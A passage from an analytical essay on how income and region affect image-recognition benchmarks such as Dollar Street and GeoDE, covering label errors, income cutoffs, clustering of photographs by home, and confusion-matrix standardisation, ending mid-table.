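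In each of seven countries (China, India, Ethiopia, Nigeria, the United States, Romania and Russia), three people looked at a sample of 30 photographs and answered yes or no to whether the function label described the image. They accepted 90% of the labels overall, ranging from 87% in Nigeria to 97% in Romania.

The raters agreed less about which labels were bad. The appendix to *Culture Affordance Atlas* reports raw agreement of 80%, but a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.27. Such measures fall sharply when nearly every answer is yes, and two alternatives that are less sensitive to this gave 0.73 and 0.83. The 90% figure is therefore believable as an average, but it is weak evidence about any particular photograph.

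These people judged only the function labels, not whether "straw mat" was the right name or whether the original topic fitted the picture. The paper's best-known figure, an average mismatch of 38.25% between topic and object, comes from GPT-4o, which compared the topics with object names, most of which the other models had produced. If LLaVA mistook a charpai for a table, the error would count as a mismatch in Dollar Street. Generative models may well make more such errors on pictures of poor homes, so researchers who use this method risk blaming the labels for the weakness they want to measure.

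The 38.25% figure is an average over topics, so a topic with ten photographs counts as much as one with 800, and the share of mislabelled photographs could be higher or lower. The paper's closing discussion describes it as the share of topics that "suffer from label misalignment", which is a different claim. Some topics are activities, such as "get water", and would rarely match the name of an object even if the photograph and label were both perfect. The paper also does not break the figure down by income, so it is not evidence that mismatches are more common in poor homes.

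Even so, the two results are what one would expect if Dollar Street's labels usually described an object's use correctly but often misnamed it. People accepted 90% of the labels as statements of use, while a model's results often showed a mismatch between the name and the object. The samples and judges differ, so one figure cannot be subtracted from the other.

The team also checked the label lists of seven image datasets for the 100 objects that appeared least often after relabelling. Open Images had 61 of them, Dollar Street five and GeoDE none. Thirty-four were missing from all seven, including the charpai, the clay pot and tooth powder. A "clay stove" counts as missing even where a dataset has "stove", so the comparison shows how often a model restricted to a fixed list would have to use a broader name instead of the exact one. It is a poor measure of poverty, since the objects also include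 laundry pods, LED lights and electric heaters.

### What the function labels changed

Function labels reduced the recall gap by a median of 6 points across topics in CLIP and 11 in SigLIP 2. Nwatu and colleagues calculated each topic's gap with both kinds of label and tested the differences, which are very unlikely to be due to chance. Function labels also halved the increase in CLIP's similarity scores from one income range to the next, from 0.004 to 0.002.

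A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better recognition in poor homes, however, since CLIP's overall recall also fell. Suppose vaguer wording cut recall by a quarter in every home, from 20% to 15% in poor ones and from 60% to 45% in rich ones. The gap would shrink from 40 points to 30 without recognition improving in any home. Whether a smaller gap could ever justify lower recall is a question about fairness.

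Evidence suggests that some of the improvement was real. With function labels, CLIP found photographs it had missed with topic labels, including stoves from homes with monthly incomes of $85 in Bangladesh and $137 in Cameroon. The results for phrases that combined topic and function are stronger evidence, because these phrases raised recall in the poorer quartiles, which a general loss of precision cannot explain.

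Part of the fall in recall may itself be a labelling problem. The team changed the search phrase but still counted a photograph as correct only if it carried the original topic. When they replaced "dishwasher" with "an object that cleans dishes and utensils", one of the highest-scoring photographs showed a dishwashing brush. It counted as an error, although a dishwashing brush does clean dishes. (A hairbrush and a toothbrush scored just as highly, and those were real mistakes.)

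### Do people from the same region accept the labels?

The labels may look wrong only to outsiders. If people in Malawi ordinarily call a straw mat a bed, the label "bed" is correct there, and a model that misses it has not learned the local usage. Gustafson and colleagues tested a similar idea.

The team asked 12 annotators in Indonesia to record how each of nearly 14,000 photographs differed from typical examples of its class, and whether they agreed with its label. The annotators disputed 2,476 labels, or 18.1%. The paper presents this as a share of Dollar Street, but it is a share of the photographs in the study, which covered only those whose labels the team could match to ImageNet classes. The typical examples may have made the annotators stricter. For each class, the team normally used the three photographs that a classifier had recognised most confidently, so the annotators probably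 compared a straw mat labelled as a bed with three conventional beds.

Gustafson and colleagues then sent the disputed photographs to new raters in several countries and collected 12,507 judgements, about five per photograph. Raters from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for raters from elsewhere. The team concluded that regional differences in how people understand the labels are not an important source of variation in Dollar Street.

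The main text mentions 79 raters in six countries, while the appendix lists 44 in five: India, Nigeria, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. According to the appendix, one rater per country judged each photograph. Five countries would produce 12,380 judgements and six would produce 14,856, so the appendix is probably more accurate. If it is right, no rater from Europe judged the European photographs.

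The result is good evidence against the idea that the disputed labels are correct in local usage. If they were, raters from the region should have accepted them more often than other raters did, but they accepted them slightly less often. The result also suggests that the Indonesian annotators were too strict, since the new raters upheld about half of the disputed labels. Multiplying the 18.1% of labels in dispute by the new raters' rejection rate of roughly 47% gives 8.5%, a rough estimate of how often a new rater would reject a label in the whole set. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because this estimate assumes that new raters would accept every label the first annotators accepted.

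But the experiment compares regions, while the premise is mainly about income. A Nigerian rater counts as local for a photograph from rural Malawi, and paid annotators probably do not share poor households' habits, such as cleaning their teeth with charcoal. The paper does not report rejection rates by income. The experiment also could not detect labels that seem natural in Indonesia but odd in Nigeria, because the team rechecked only those the Indonesian annotators had disputed.

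A label can be wrong even when raters in every region agree about what it means. If raters everywhere reject "toilet paper" for a picture of a leaf, they all understand the label in the same way, and it is wrong. Gustafson and colleagues ruled out regional differences in understanding as an explanation for the disputes, but the disputed labels can still distort a score. The most disputed classes were toilet paper (rejected 88.4% of the time), refrigerators (83.5%) and toothbrushes (79.3%). Raters instead proposed words such as "clay pots", "fish", "stick", "hand" and "bucket", which name what they could see.

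### How large a gap wrong labels could create

If a model's true accuracy is a, and a share w of the labels is wrong and always counts against it, then:

measured accuracy = (1 − w) × a

If a model recognises 80% of objects in rich and poor homes alike, but 30% of the labels are wrong in poor homes and 5% in rich ones, its measured accuracy is 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% in poor homes and 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% in rich ones. The label errors alone create a 20-point gap. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell this model from one that really was 20 points worse in poor homes.

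The dispute rates do not show how much of this happens in Dollar Street, because that depends on which homes have the wrong labels. If the estimated 8.5% were spread evenly across incomes, they would create no gap for a model that was equally accurate everywhere. Low-income homes supply about 18% of the photographs in Gustafson and colleagues' table of image counts. If all the wrong labels were in those homes, nearly half of the labels there would be wrong, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% would appear to do about 39 points worse there. That is more than the 25.7-point gap that the paper reports for CLIP. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range between them is too wide for the average rate to help much.

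Comparing individual classes is more informative. Toilet paper, sofas, showers and kitchen sinks are among both the ten most disputed classes and the ten with the widest income gaps in the same paper. With roughly a hundred classes, about one would be expected to appear in both lists by chance. In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu and colleagues write that CLIP "would be expected to perform poorly" on their examples of unusual "toilet paper" and "refrigerators".

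But the gap is also wide for objects whose labels hardly anyone disputes. The table below shows the rejection rates alongside CLIP's recall in the poorest and richest quartiles.

| Topic | Labels rejected on recheck (Gustafson and colleagues) | CLIP's recall, poor (*Bridging the Digital Divide*) | CLIP's recall, rich | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet paper | 88.4% | 7.3% | 86.5% | 79.2 |
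| Toothbrush | 79.3% | 17.0% | 64.4% | 47.4 |
| Armchair | 70.6% | 24.6% | 66.7% | 42.1 |
| Books | 15.0% | 21.9% | 78.2% | 56.3 |
| Ceiling | 15.0% | 9.9% | 63.0% | 53.1 |
| Plate of food | 12.3% | 11.0% | 46.2% | 35.2 |

The two studies used different selections of photographs, and the rejection rates cover only labels that someone had already disputed. Still, the gap for books is wider than the gap for toothbrushes, and the label "book" means the same thing in any home. Wrong labels may explain much of the gap for toilet paper, but they are unlikely to explain the gaps for books or ceilings.

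### Removing the disputed photographs

The obvious remedy is to remove every photograph with a doubtful label. In the invented example, this would leave 70% of the photographs from poor homes and 95% of those from rich homes. The model would score 80% on both groups, eliminating the gap.

The income gap would disappear partly because the test had become easier for the model. The remaining photographs from poor homes would mostly show things that rich families own too. Without the leaf, the chewing stick and the clay pot, the test would miss much of what makes life in a poor home different. A researcher could then report that the model recognises refrigerators equally well at every income, but that result would leave out families who keep their food cool in some other way.

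A better remedy is to correct the labels, which keeps those objects in the test. If the model could name only 40% of the relabelled objects, because they are rarer in its training data, it would score 68% in the poor homes and 78% in the rich ones.

| Treatment of the wrong labels | Poor homes | Rich homes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them against the model | 56% | 76% | 20 |
| Remove the photographs | 80% | 80% | 0 |
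| Correct the labels | 68% | 78% | 10 |

In this example, keeping the labels doubles the gap and removing the photographs hides it. But relabelling is expensive if people do it, and if models do it, their errors on photographs from poor homes become part of the answer key. *Culture Affordance Atlas* provides much of the material for a corrected test, and its object names would be far more useful if people who know the homes checked them. *Bridging the Digital Divide* had already called for "flexible labels" that take account of who provides the photograph, and for people from every income group and country to take part in labelling. A scorer with such labels could accept either "straw mat" or "bed".

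Until somebody does this work, researchers can at least report where people disagree. For *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026), twelve people from Montreal community organisations described 100 street scenes along 30 dimensions, which included both visible features and general impressions. Seven models tended to match the human consensus better on dimensions where the people agreed more with one another. Mushkani argues that researchers should keep the disputed dimensions but publish the level of human agreement and the number of people who declined to answer alongside the models' scores.

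The parallel is imperfect because people may never agree on whether a street feels welcoming, but they can usually settle whether an object is a straw mat. A Dollar Street study could still easily copy the reporting by giving two accuracies for each income group, one for photographs whose label names the object and one for photographs whose label states only its use.

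## Grouping households by income and region

To compare income groups, researchers must decide which homes count as poor. Those who use Dollar Street have chosen several different cutoffs, and the groups on either side often contain fewer homes than one would expect from the number of photographs. Both problems are relevant to the third premise, that the groups are well drawn and large enough.

### What the income figure counts

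Dollar Street's income figure is an estimate of monthly consumption, based on what the family tells the photographer and adjusted for household size and local prices. A full survey would measure consumption much more carefully. The World Bank counts goods that a household buys, grows, exchanges or receives as gifts, along with the use it gets from durable possessions and the rent that owners would otherwise pay for their homes. A photographer who spends a day in the house is unlikely to price all of these. Gapminder contrasts its method with the World Bank's living-standards surveys, which rely on detailed questions and skilled interviewers.

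Gapminder's weighted head count also makes the figure hard to compare with ordinary poverty statistics. Two parents and four children count as 2.7 adults (1 + 0.5 + 4 × 0.3), so if they consume $405 a month, they appear on Dollar Street at $150. A person living alone on $150 a month appears at the same point, but has about $4.90 a day, while the family has about $2.20 per person. Gapminder's *Income Mountains Dataset* (2023), which estimates how many people in the world live at each income, uses dollars per person per day at 2017 prices. A researcher therefore can't place a Dollar Street home in the world's income distribution just by dividing its monthly figure by 30.

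Under one of Gapminder's corrections, no family with a car is listed below $240 a month, so no car-owning family can fall into the poor quartile, which ends at $195. The income groups therefore depend partly on what the photographs show, which probably makes the link between a home's recorded income and its appearance look slightly closer than it is.

### Quartiles and buckets

The cuts between the income quartiles in *Bridging the Digital Divide* fall near $195, $690 and $2,000 a month. Goyal and colleagues instead used a formula:

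bucket = round(ln(income) / 3)

The result is 1 (low) for incomes up to about $90, 2 (medium) up to about $1,808 and 3 (high) above that. The paper's formula uses "log" without a base, which must mean the natural logarithm, because base 10 would put every home between $32 and $31,623 in the same bucket. The paper's table gives $1,700 as the lower edge of the high bucket, but this is probably rounded, since the formula would put a home with an income of $1,700 in the medium bucket.

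| Monthly income | ln(income) / 3 | Income bucket | Income quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 1.36 | low | poor |
| $150 | 1.67 | medium | poor |
| $500 | 2.07 | medium | low-mid |
| $1,500 | 2.44 | medium | up-mid |
| $1,900 | 2.52 | high | up-mid |
| $5,000 | 2.84 | high | rich |

A household with $150 a month is thus "poor" in one paper and "medium" in another. The richest homes in the medium bucket have about twenty times the income of the poorest, and the bucket contains 177 of the 289 homes in Goyal and colleagues' copy of Dollar Street.

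The choice of groups can change the size of a gap even when the model and photographs stay the same. Suppose accuracy rises by 5 points each time income doubles, and a typical home in the low bucket has $60 a month while one in the poor quartile has $95. The low bucket would then score about 3 points lower than the poor quartile. The top groups in the two schemes start at similar incomes, so the gap between top and bottom would be wider with the buckets by most of those 3 points.

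Errors in the income figures matter more when there are more cuts. An error of 25%, which Gapminder considers quite possible, could move a home recorded at between $156 and $260 across the $195 line. The number of photographs affected can be estimated from a chart by Gaviria Rojas and colleagues that shows how many images fall in each income range. If incomes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range, about 30% of the photographs come from homes close enough to a quartile cut that they could be in the wrong group, compared with about 17% for the buckets. Random errors of this kind mix richer homes with poorer ones and usually make a gap look smaller than it is.

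*Beyond Words* (2025), which tests whether photographs of people change a model's answers to questions about values, uses another definition of "high" and "low" income. It sorts Dollar Street images by the World Bank's income classes, merging high and upper-middle into "high income" and lower-middle and low into "low income". The World Bank assigns these classes to whole countries, so a poor family in an upper-middle-income country such as Brazil would count as high-income.

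Household incomes in *STAMP* start at $210 a month, so none of its households would be in the poor quartile, and nearly all would be in the medium bucket. Its "low-income" homes are therefore only moderately poor. The method's ranking of models matched their actual accuracy less closely for these homes (a Spearman correlation of 0.777) than for the high-income ones (0.873).

### A quarter of the photographs is not a quarter of humanity

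The quartiles divide images, and the number of images from a country has little to do with its population. Colombia has 2,322 photographs for 51 million people, while China has 1,754 for about 1.4 billion. In any average over photographs, a person in Colombia therefore counts more than thirty times as much as a person in China. Contributions also vary by home, from 1 to 346 topics with a median of 118, according to Gaviria Rojas and colleagues.

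The poor quartile is therefore the quarter of the collection's photographs that come from its poorest homes. Its recall score applies to those photographs, not to the poorest quarter of the world's people.

A researcher could convert the incomes to the same units and then weight the homes to match the world's income distribution. This would correct the proportions of rich and poor, but the sample still would not be random, because it consists of families whom photographers found and persuaded to take part. According to the dataset's datasheet, *Dollar Street Dataset*, it is difficult to check whether the sample is representative, since the larger set is every object in every home in the world.

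### Region and income overlap

Goyal and colleagues counted the homes in each combination of region and income bucket.

| Income bucket | Africa | Asia | Europe | The Americas | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 37 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| Medium | 23 | 111 | 17 | 26 | 177 |
| High | 3 | 17 | 17 | 13 | 50 |
| All | 63 | 148 | 34 | 44 | 289 |

Africa supplies 60% of the low-income homes and 6% of the high-income ones. Half of the European homes are in the high-income bucket and none are in the low-income one. Comparing Africa with Europe therefore also means comparing poor homes with rich ones.

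Goyal and colleagues measured a gap of about 25 points between low-income and high-income homes, and one of about 20 points between Africa and Europe. It would be a mistake to read these as two separate disadvantages that add up to 45 points for a poor African home. Suppose that region made no difference at all, and that a model scored 45% in low-income homes, 60% in medium ones and 70% in high ones, wherever they were. The regional averages would be:

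Africa: (37 × 45 + 23 × 60 + 3 × 70) / 63 = 51.7%

Europe: (17 × 60 + 17 × 70) / 34 = 65.0%

The model would do 13 points worse in Africa purely because the African homes are poorer. The score for medium homes in this example is invented, but with a 25-point income gap, any value between the low and high scores produces a regional gap of 11 to 15 points. So income could account for more than half of the 20-point gap that Goyal and colleagues found between Africa and Europe, and for even more if the African homes in the broad medium bucket are poorer than the European ones.

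Since region and income overlap, a regional gap can also look like an income gap. If accuracy depended only on region, and were 50% in Africa, 65% in Asia and the Americas and 70% in Europe, the high-income bucket would score about 10 percentage points more than the low-income one, because so many of the low-income homes are in Africa.

These 289 homes can't be used to measure how well a model does in low-income European homes, or whether it does better there than in low-income African homes. A regression fitted to the data can still give an estimate for low-income European homes, but only by assuming that poverty lowers accuracy by the same amount in Europe as elsewhere. The score for high-income African homes is an average over three families, so one unusual kitchen would noticeably change it.

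Asia has homes in all three buckets, so it is the best region for studying income with region held roughly constant, although it stretches from Jordan to South Korea. The medium bucket has at least 17 homes in every region, so it can be used to compare regions at roughly similar incomes, but its income range is wide enough that the regions may still differ in wealth. The 2019 analysis of Indian photographs by DeVries and colleagues remains valuable because it compared incomes within a single country.

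The research version of Dollar Street has more homes but a similar pattern. Nwatu and colleagues note that most of its European households are in the two richer quartiles. When they ranked countries by CLIP's recall, seven of the bottom ten were African countries with low average incomes. Most of the top ten had high average incomes, with Guatemala as an exception. Either poverty or region could explain this ranking, and the ranking alone cannot show which does.

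### Many photographs, few homes

Fifty-three photographs from one house provide less evidence than fifty-three from different houses, because the same person usually took them on the same day, with the same camera and in the same light. The same walls and floors also appear in the background. If the rooms are so dark that a model misses the stove, the model will probably miss some of the other objects too.

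Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of photographs per home, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the results from one home are. It is 0 when results from the same home are no more alike than results from different homes, and 1 when the model gets either all of a home's photographs right or all of them wrong. Dividing the total number of photographs by the design effect gives the number of independent photographs that would provide the same information.

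The high-income bucket has 50 homes, and Goyal and colleagues' copy has an average of 53 images per home, so the bucket contains about 2,650 images. They do not report ρ, but if it were 0.1, for example, the design effect would be 1 + 52 × 0.1 = 6.2, and the 2,650 images would be as informative as about 427 independent images.

The table below shows the same calculation for other values of ρ. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a measured accuracy of 70%.

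| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent images | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2,650 | ±1.7 points |
| 0.05 | 3.6 | 736 | ±3.3 points |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 427 | ±4.3 points |
| 0.2 | 11.4 | 232 | ±5.9 points |
| 1 | 53.0 | 50 | ±12.7 points |

With ρ at 0.1, the true margin is two and a half times as wide as the ±1.7 points calculated by treating every photograph as independent. Narrowing it much would require photographing more rich homes, because taking more pictures in the same homes would barely help. With 1,000 photographs from each of the 50 homes, the equivalent number of independent images would rise only from 427 to 495, and it could never exceed 500.

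Even after this correction, the main gaps are clearly real differences between these groups of homes, whatever their cause. At ρ = 0.1, the 25-point income gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the 20-point gap between Africa and Europe has a margin of about 7.

Scores for single countries are much less precise. The 289 homes come from 54 countries, or about five per country. At the same ρ, the score for a country with five homes has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the difference between two such countries has a margin of about 19. Chance alone could therefore produce a gap between two such countries about as large as the 15 to 20 points that DeVries and colleagues reported between individual countries. Canada's score in the research version is even less reliable, because all 45 of its images come from one household.

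Even these margins may be too narrow, because the formula above treats the homes as independent. Homes in the same country may share a photographer, and neighbouring homes may share building materials and brands.

The datasheet gives an average of 118 photographs per home for the research version, but 38,479 images divided by 404 homes is about 95. The 118 may come from the median number of topics per home, which is also 118.

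### Averaging within each home first

Goyal and colleagues designed their test around this problem. It has two steps.

In some homes, the same image appears several times under different labels. Goyal and colleagues first count each such image only once, which reduces the total from 16,073 images to 15,222. They mark an image correct if any of its labels is among the model's top five answers. This also partly solves the overlapping-label problem, since a model no longer loses a point for answering "spices" when an image with that label also appears under another one.

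They then calculate the accuracy in each home and average the homes' scores within each group. Suppose a group has two homes, and a model gets 80% of 130 photographs right in one and 40% of 10 photographs right in the other. The average over photographs is 108/140, or 77%, which mostly reflects the home with more photographs. The average over homes is 60%.

Treating each home as one observation also gives a realistic margin of error. In the example of 50 homes with ρ at 0.1, the homes' scores would have a standard deviation of about 16 points. Dividing by the square root of 50 gives a standard error of 2.2 points and a margin of ±4.3, the same as before. The researcher no longer has to guess ρ, because the spread of the homes' scores reflects it. Meta's researchers later scored the DINOv2 and DINOv3 image encoders this way.

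Averaging scores by household gives a home with ten photographs the same weight as a home with 130, even though its score is noisier. The average describes the typical home rather than the typical photograph, so a gap calculated this way may differ from one calculated over images.

Averaging within homes does not remove the overlap between region and income, because Africa still has 37 low-income homes and Europe still has none. It also does not change the mix of objects in each group.

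### A study that models income and national development together

*Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* tries to separate a family's income from its country's development. Michelle Greene and three colleagues used 1,193 Dollar Street photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms from 54 countries. They describe a random sample of up to ten images per country, but that would give at most 540 images, so the limit was presumably ten per room type.

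Six image classifiers had to identify the room as one of the 365 scene categories in Places, a large collection of web images. Three were trained directly on Places. The other three were trained on ImageNet, and the team retrained only their last layer on Places. The table compares the first three classifiers' results on the standard Places test and on Dollar Street.

| Classifier | Top-1, Places | Top-1, Dollar Street | Top-5, Places | Top-5, Dollar Street |
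|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53% | 21% | 83% | 47% |
| ResNet-18 | 55% | 32% | 85% | 59% |
| ResNet-50 | 55% | 33% | 85% | 62% |

The drop of 22 to 36 points shows that these classifiers do badly on photographs of ordinary homes, but it doesn't measure the effect of poverty. The Dollar Street images include rich homes, and the four kinds of room may be easier or harder to recognize than the full set of 365 categories in the Places test.

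The evidence about poverty comes from a statistical model that predicts whether each answer is correct. The model includes the logarithm of the family's income and the country's category on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines life expectancy, education and national income per head. It also accounts for differences in how hard the photographs are and how good the classifiers are.

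The coefficient for income, which measures the change in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, was 1.16 for top-1 accuracy and 1.55 for top-5. If the team used natural logarithms of income, as is usual, doubling a family's income multiplies the odds of a correct top-1 answer by 2^1.16, or about 2.2. This would raise a photograph's chance of a correct answer from 30% to 49%. For top-5 accuracy, the odds almost triple. A whole group's average would change less, because many photographs are so easy or so hard that income makes little difference.

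The country's development also predicted the older classifiers' accuracy, but the paper's trend test compares the four development categories without adjusting for income. The results for insulting labels are more informative because they do adjust for it. The team picked out nine categories that would be offensive as descriptions of somebody's home, such as "slum", "jail cell" and "junkyard". At least one of them appeared among the top five answers for 27% of the images. This was more likely when the family had a lower income, and also when it lived in a less developed country, even after adjusting for income. For these classifiers, the country seems to have mattered in some way that family income did not capture.

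The team also asked GPT-4V, a generative model that OpenAI released in 2023, to name each place with a single label. Its accuracy was 43% in countries with low development, 56% in those with medium, 79% in those with high and 91% in those with very high development. Once the statistical model included family income, a country's development category no longer had a significant effect. The income coefficient was 1.04 (95% interval 0.80 to 1.27).

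This is the best evidence here that a large difference between countries can mostly reflect the incomes of the families in the photographs. But a non-significant effect of country may not be zero. Rich families and highly developed countries go together in this sample too, which limits the information available to separate their effects, so a moderate effect of country could easily go undetected.

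Many of GPT-4V's answers were vague, which made them less useful but not wrong. It used general words such as "room" or "dwelling" for 37% of the photographs from the least developed countries and 5% of those from the most developed. If the team counted these answers as errors, as the percentages suggest, they make up about two-thirds of the errors for the least developed countries. The team suggests that the model may use general words when it is unsure, or that OpenAI may have trained it to avoid giving offence.

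The statistical model does not account for several photographs coming from the same home, so its intervals are probably too narrow. The error is small because each home supplies few images. If the 1,193 photographs came from 264 homes, each home supplied about 4.5 on average, and a within-home correlation (ρ) of 0.1 would give a design effect of 1.35. The interval for GPT-4V would widen to about 0.77 to 1.31, which is still far from zero.

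To see whether the pattern holds within one country, the researchers collected 795,856 photographs from Airbnb listings across the United States. The photographs had no correct labels, so the researchers measured entropy instead, which is higher when a classifier spreads its probability over many categories. Entropy was slightly lower in counties with higher incomes. The coefficient was −0.007, while AlexNet's average entropy was around 3 bits. With so many photographs, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. The test is also a weak way to study poverty because it uses the average income of a county, and hosts choose their pictures to attract paying guests.

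### What regional balance adds

Ramaswamy and colleagues avoided the lopsided coverage in GeoDE by paying for roughly equal numbers of photographs from each region. The dataset has 61,940 images across 40 classes and six regions, or about 258 per class in each region. So a region cannot score badly just because it has more pictures of hard-to-recognise objects, as it could on Dollar Street. They tested CLIP and a classifier they trained on part of ImageNet.

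| Region | CLIP | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 85.8% | 69.9% |
| The Americas | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| West Asia | 84.0% | 69.4% |
| Southeast Asia | 81.9% | 67.3% |
| East Asia | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| Africa | 78.7% | 62.7% |

Clustering is less of a concern here because more than 4,500 people contributed, each supplying about 14 images on average. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.3, and CLIP's 7.1-point gap between Europe and Africa has a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

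Regional differences also appear within individual objects. CLIP recognised 88% of European fences but about 60% of those from Africa and Southeast Asia. It recognised 95% of stoves from the Americas and 67% of those from East Asia. To check whether such differences could be due to chance, Ramaswamy and colleagues randomly divided each object's photographs into six groups, 500 times, and recorded how much the groups' accuracy varied. For 31 of the 40 objects, the highest or lowest regional score fell outside the range that contained 95% of the random results. Chance alone would produce perhaps ten such objects if each region counts as a separate test. With a 99.9% range, the number fell from 31 to 21, though 500 random divisions are too few to estimate the limits of that range precisely.

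In the table, both models did worse on East Asia than on Southeast Asia, even though the East Asian photographs come mainly from richer countries. Their main sources are China, Japan and South Korea, which are richer on average than Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand, the main sources for Southeast Asia. Something other than national wealth must therefore be involved, whether in the region, the objects or the photographs. GeoDE thus supports a regional difference that poverty does not explain, and Dollar Street is poorly suited to show such a difference.

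For Africa, the question remains open because GeoDE doesn't record household incomes. Its African contributors may have been poorer than its European ones, and nobody can adjust for that. All the contributors had a camera phone and an account with Appen, the company that recruited them, which probably excludes homes like those Dollar Street lists at $40 a month. GeoDE's 7-point gap may be smaller than Dollar Street's partly because the poorest Africans are missing and partly because its photographs are clearer.

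The regions also cover fewer countries than their names suggest. The Americas, for instance, are mainly Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, without the United States. South Asia is not among the six regions, although India has more photographs in Dollar Street than any other country. Comparing "Africa" or "Asia" across the two collections therefore partly means comparing different countries.

To separate income from region, a collection would need homes at every income level in every region. With the home-to-home spread assumed above, about 38 homes would be enough to measure accuracy within 5 points for one combination of region and income. Four regions and three income buckets make twelve combinations, which would require 456 homes. Dollar Street's website already has 469 families, about the number needed, but more of them would have to be poor families in Europe and rich families in Africa.

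## What confusion matrices show that average accuracy hides

Even with enough homes in every group, comparing average accuracies can mislead if the groups' photographs show different objects. A researcher needs a confusion matrix to check the fourth premise, that the averages are comparable. This table counts how often the model gave each label to photographs with each true label.

### Reading a confusion matrix

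This invented matrix covers 1,000 photographs from poor homes.

| True label | Model answered "pen" | Model answered "bed" | Model answered "toilet" | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 190 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Bed | 0 | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Toilet | 50 | 200 | 250 | 500 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. They add up to 680, so the model's accuracy is 68%.

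Dividing each row by its total gives the row-normalised matrix. Its diagonal contains the recall for each label, which is 95% for pens, 80% for beds and 50% for toilets. The other cells show which wrong labels the model gave. For instance, it labelled 40% of the toilets as beds and 10% as pens.

Precision is the share of answers in a column that are correct. The model answered "toilet" 310 times and was right 250 times, so its precision for that label is 81%.

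The 68% is an average over photographs, half of which show toilets, so toilets carry half the weight in the score. Averaging over classes instead gives each class the same weight, however many photographs it has. The result, often called balanced accuracy, is (95 + 80 + 50) / 3, or 75%.

### How the mix of objects can create a gap

Suppose the model makes the same kinds of error at the same rates in rich homes, but the 1,000 photographs from those homes show 500 pens, 300 beds and 200 toilets.

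Poor homes: 0.20 × 95 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.50 × 50 = 68%

Rich homes: 0.50 × 95 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.20 × 50 = 81.5%

The accuracy gap is 13.5 points, although the model recognises each object equally well in both groups. The mix of objects in the sample also affects precision. In the rich homes, the model would answer "toilet" 160 times and be right 100 times, so its precision for toilets would fall from 81% to 62.5% only because the sample contains fewer toilets.

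The remedy is standardisation, which demographers use to compare death rates in countries with different age structures. The researcher takes each group's recall for every topic t and averages it with one common set of weights:

standardised accuracy(g) = Σ w(t) × recall(g, t)

The weights w(t) add up to 1 and are the same for every group g. With a weight of one third for each object, both groups score 75%. With the mix in the two samples combined (35% pens, 30% beds, 35% toilets), both score 74.75%. Any other shared mix would also remove the gap, because each object's recall is the same in both groups.

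If the recalls differ, the choice of weights affects the standardised gap. If the model recognised only 30% of the toilets in poor homes and everything else stayed the same, the unadjusted gap would be 23.5 points. Standardising would reduce it to 10 points with the poor homes' mix, 6.7 with equal weights and 4 with the rich homes' mix. None of these is the only correct figure, but the poor homes' mix is the natural choice for measuring how well a model would recognise the things poor families own.

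On Dollar Street, the income gap varies a lot between classes, so the average gap depends on how the classes are weighted. Gustafson and colleagues used their annotators' notes on colour, shape, background and other features to measure how much each class differs between income groups. Roofs differed most and pens hardly at all. In the quarter of classes that varied most with income, the drop in accuracy was three times as large as in the quarter that varied least. An average that gives more weight to roofs would therefore show a larger gap than one that gives more weight to pens.

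Standardisation also can't help with a topic for which one group has no photographs. Only 199 of the 270 topics in *Bridging the Digital Divide* had photographs from all four income quartiles, so a standardised comparison of the quartiles would have to leave out the other 71.

### What remains after weighting the topics equally

GeoDE's balanced classes limit the effect of topic mix. For Dollar Street, the best available evidence comes from *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues, 2024). The paper kept 95 object classes, merged especially similar labels (such as light sources by the bed and in the living room) and dropped photographs with more than one label. It scored the remaining 23,114 images by balanced accuracy. The table shows the results for CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder.

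| Region | Top-1 balanced accuracy | Top-3 balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 59.1% | 81.1% |
| The Americas | 55.3% | 77.4% |
| Asia | 50.8% | 72.3% |
| Africa | 43.7% | 64.8% |

Average accuracy on photographs from Africa is still 15.4 points lower than on those from Europe. The difference is 15.0 and 17.4 points with two other CLIP encoders. The averages cover nearly the same objects, since at least 92 of the 95 classes have photographs from each of the three continents outside Europe.

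The income gap also remains when every type of object counts equally, as it does in balanced accuracy. Buettner and colleagues tuned CLIP's text phrases on European photographs, then tested the model on the rest of the world. With a standard tuning method, balanced accuracy was 44.3% in the low income bucket, 61.6% in the medium one and 71.1% in the high one. The 26.8-point gap between the low and high buckets is about as large as the 25 points that Goyal and colleagues found by averaging over homes. The two studies used different models and photographs, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much the mix of objects contributes. But if the mix were the main cause of the income gap, weighting objects equally should have made the gap much smaller.

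Rare classes make balanced accuracy noisy. If a class has three African photographs, its recall can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, yet it counts as much as a class with 300. Buettner and colleagues switched to ordinary accuracy for single countries because they had too few examples of each class.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

A model can also be equally accurate on two groups but make much worse mistakes on one of them. In another invented example, the model classifies photos of 100 stoves from rich homes and 100 from poor homes.

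| Stoves from | "stove" | "oven" | "cooking pots" | "rubbish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich homes | 70 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Poor homes | 70 | 3 | 5 | 22 |

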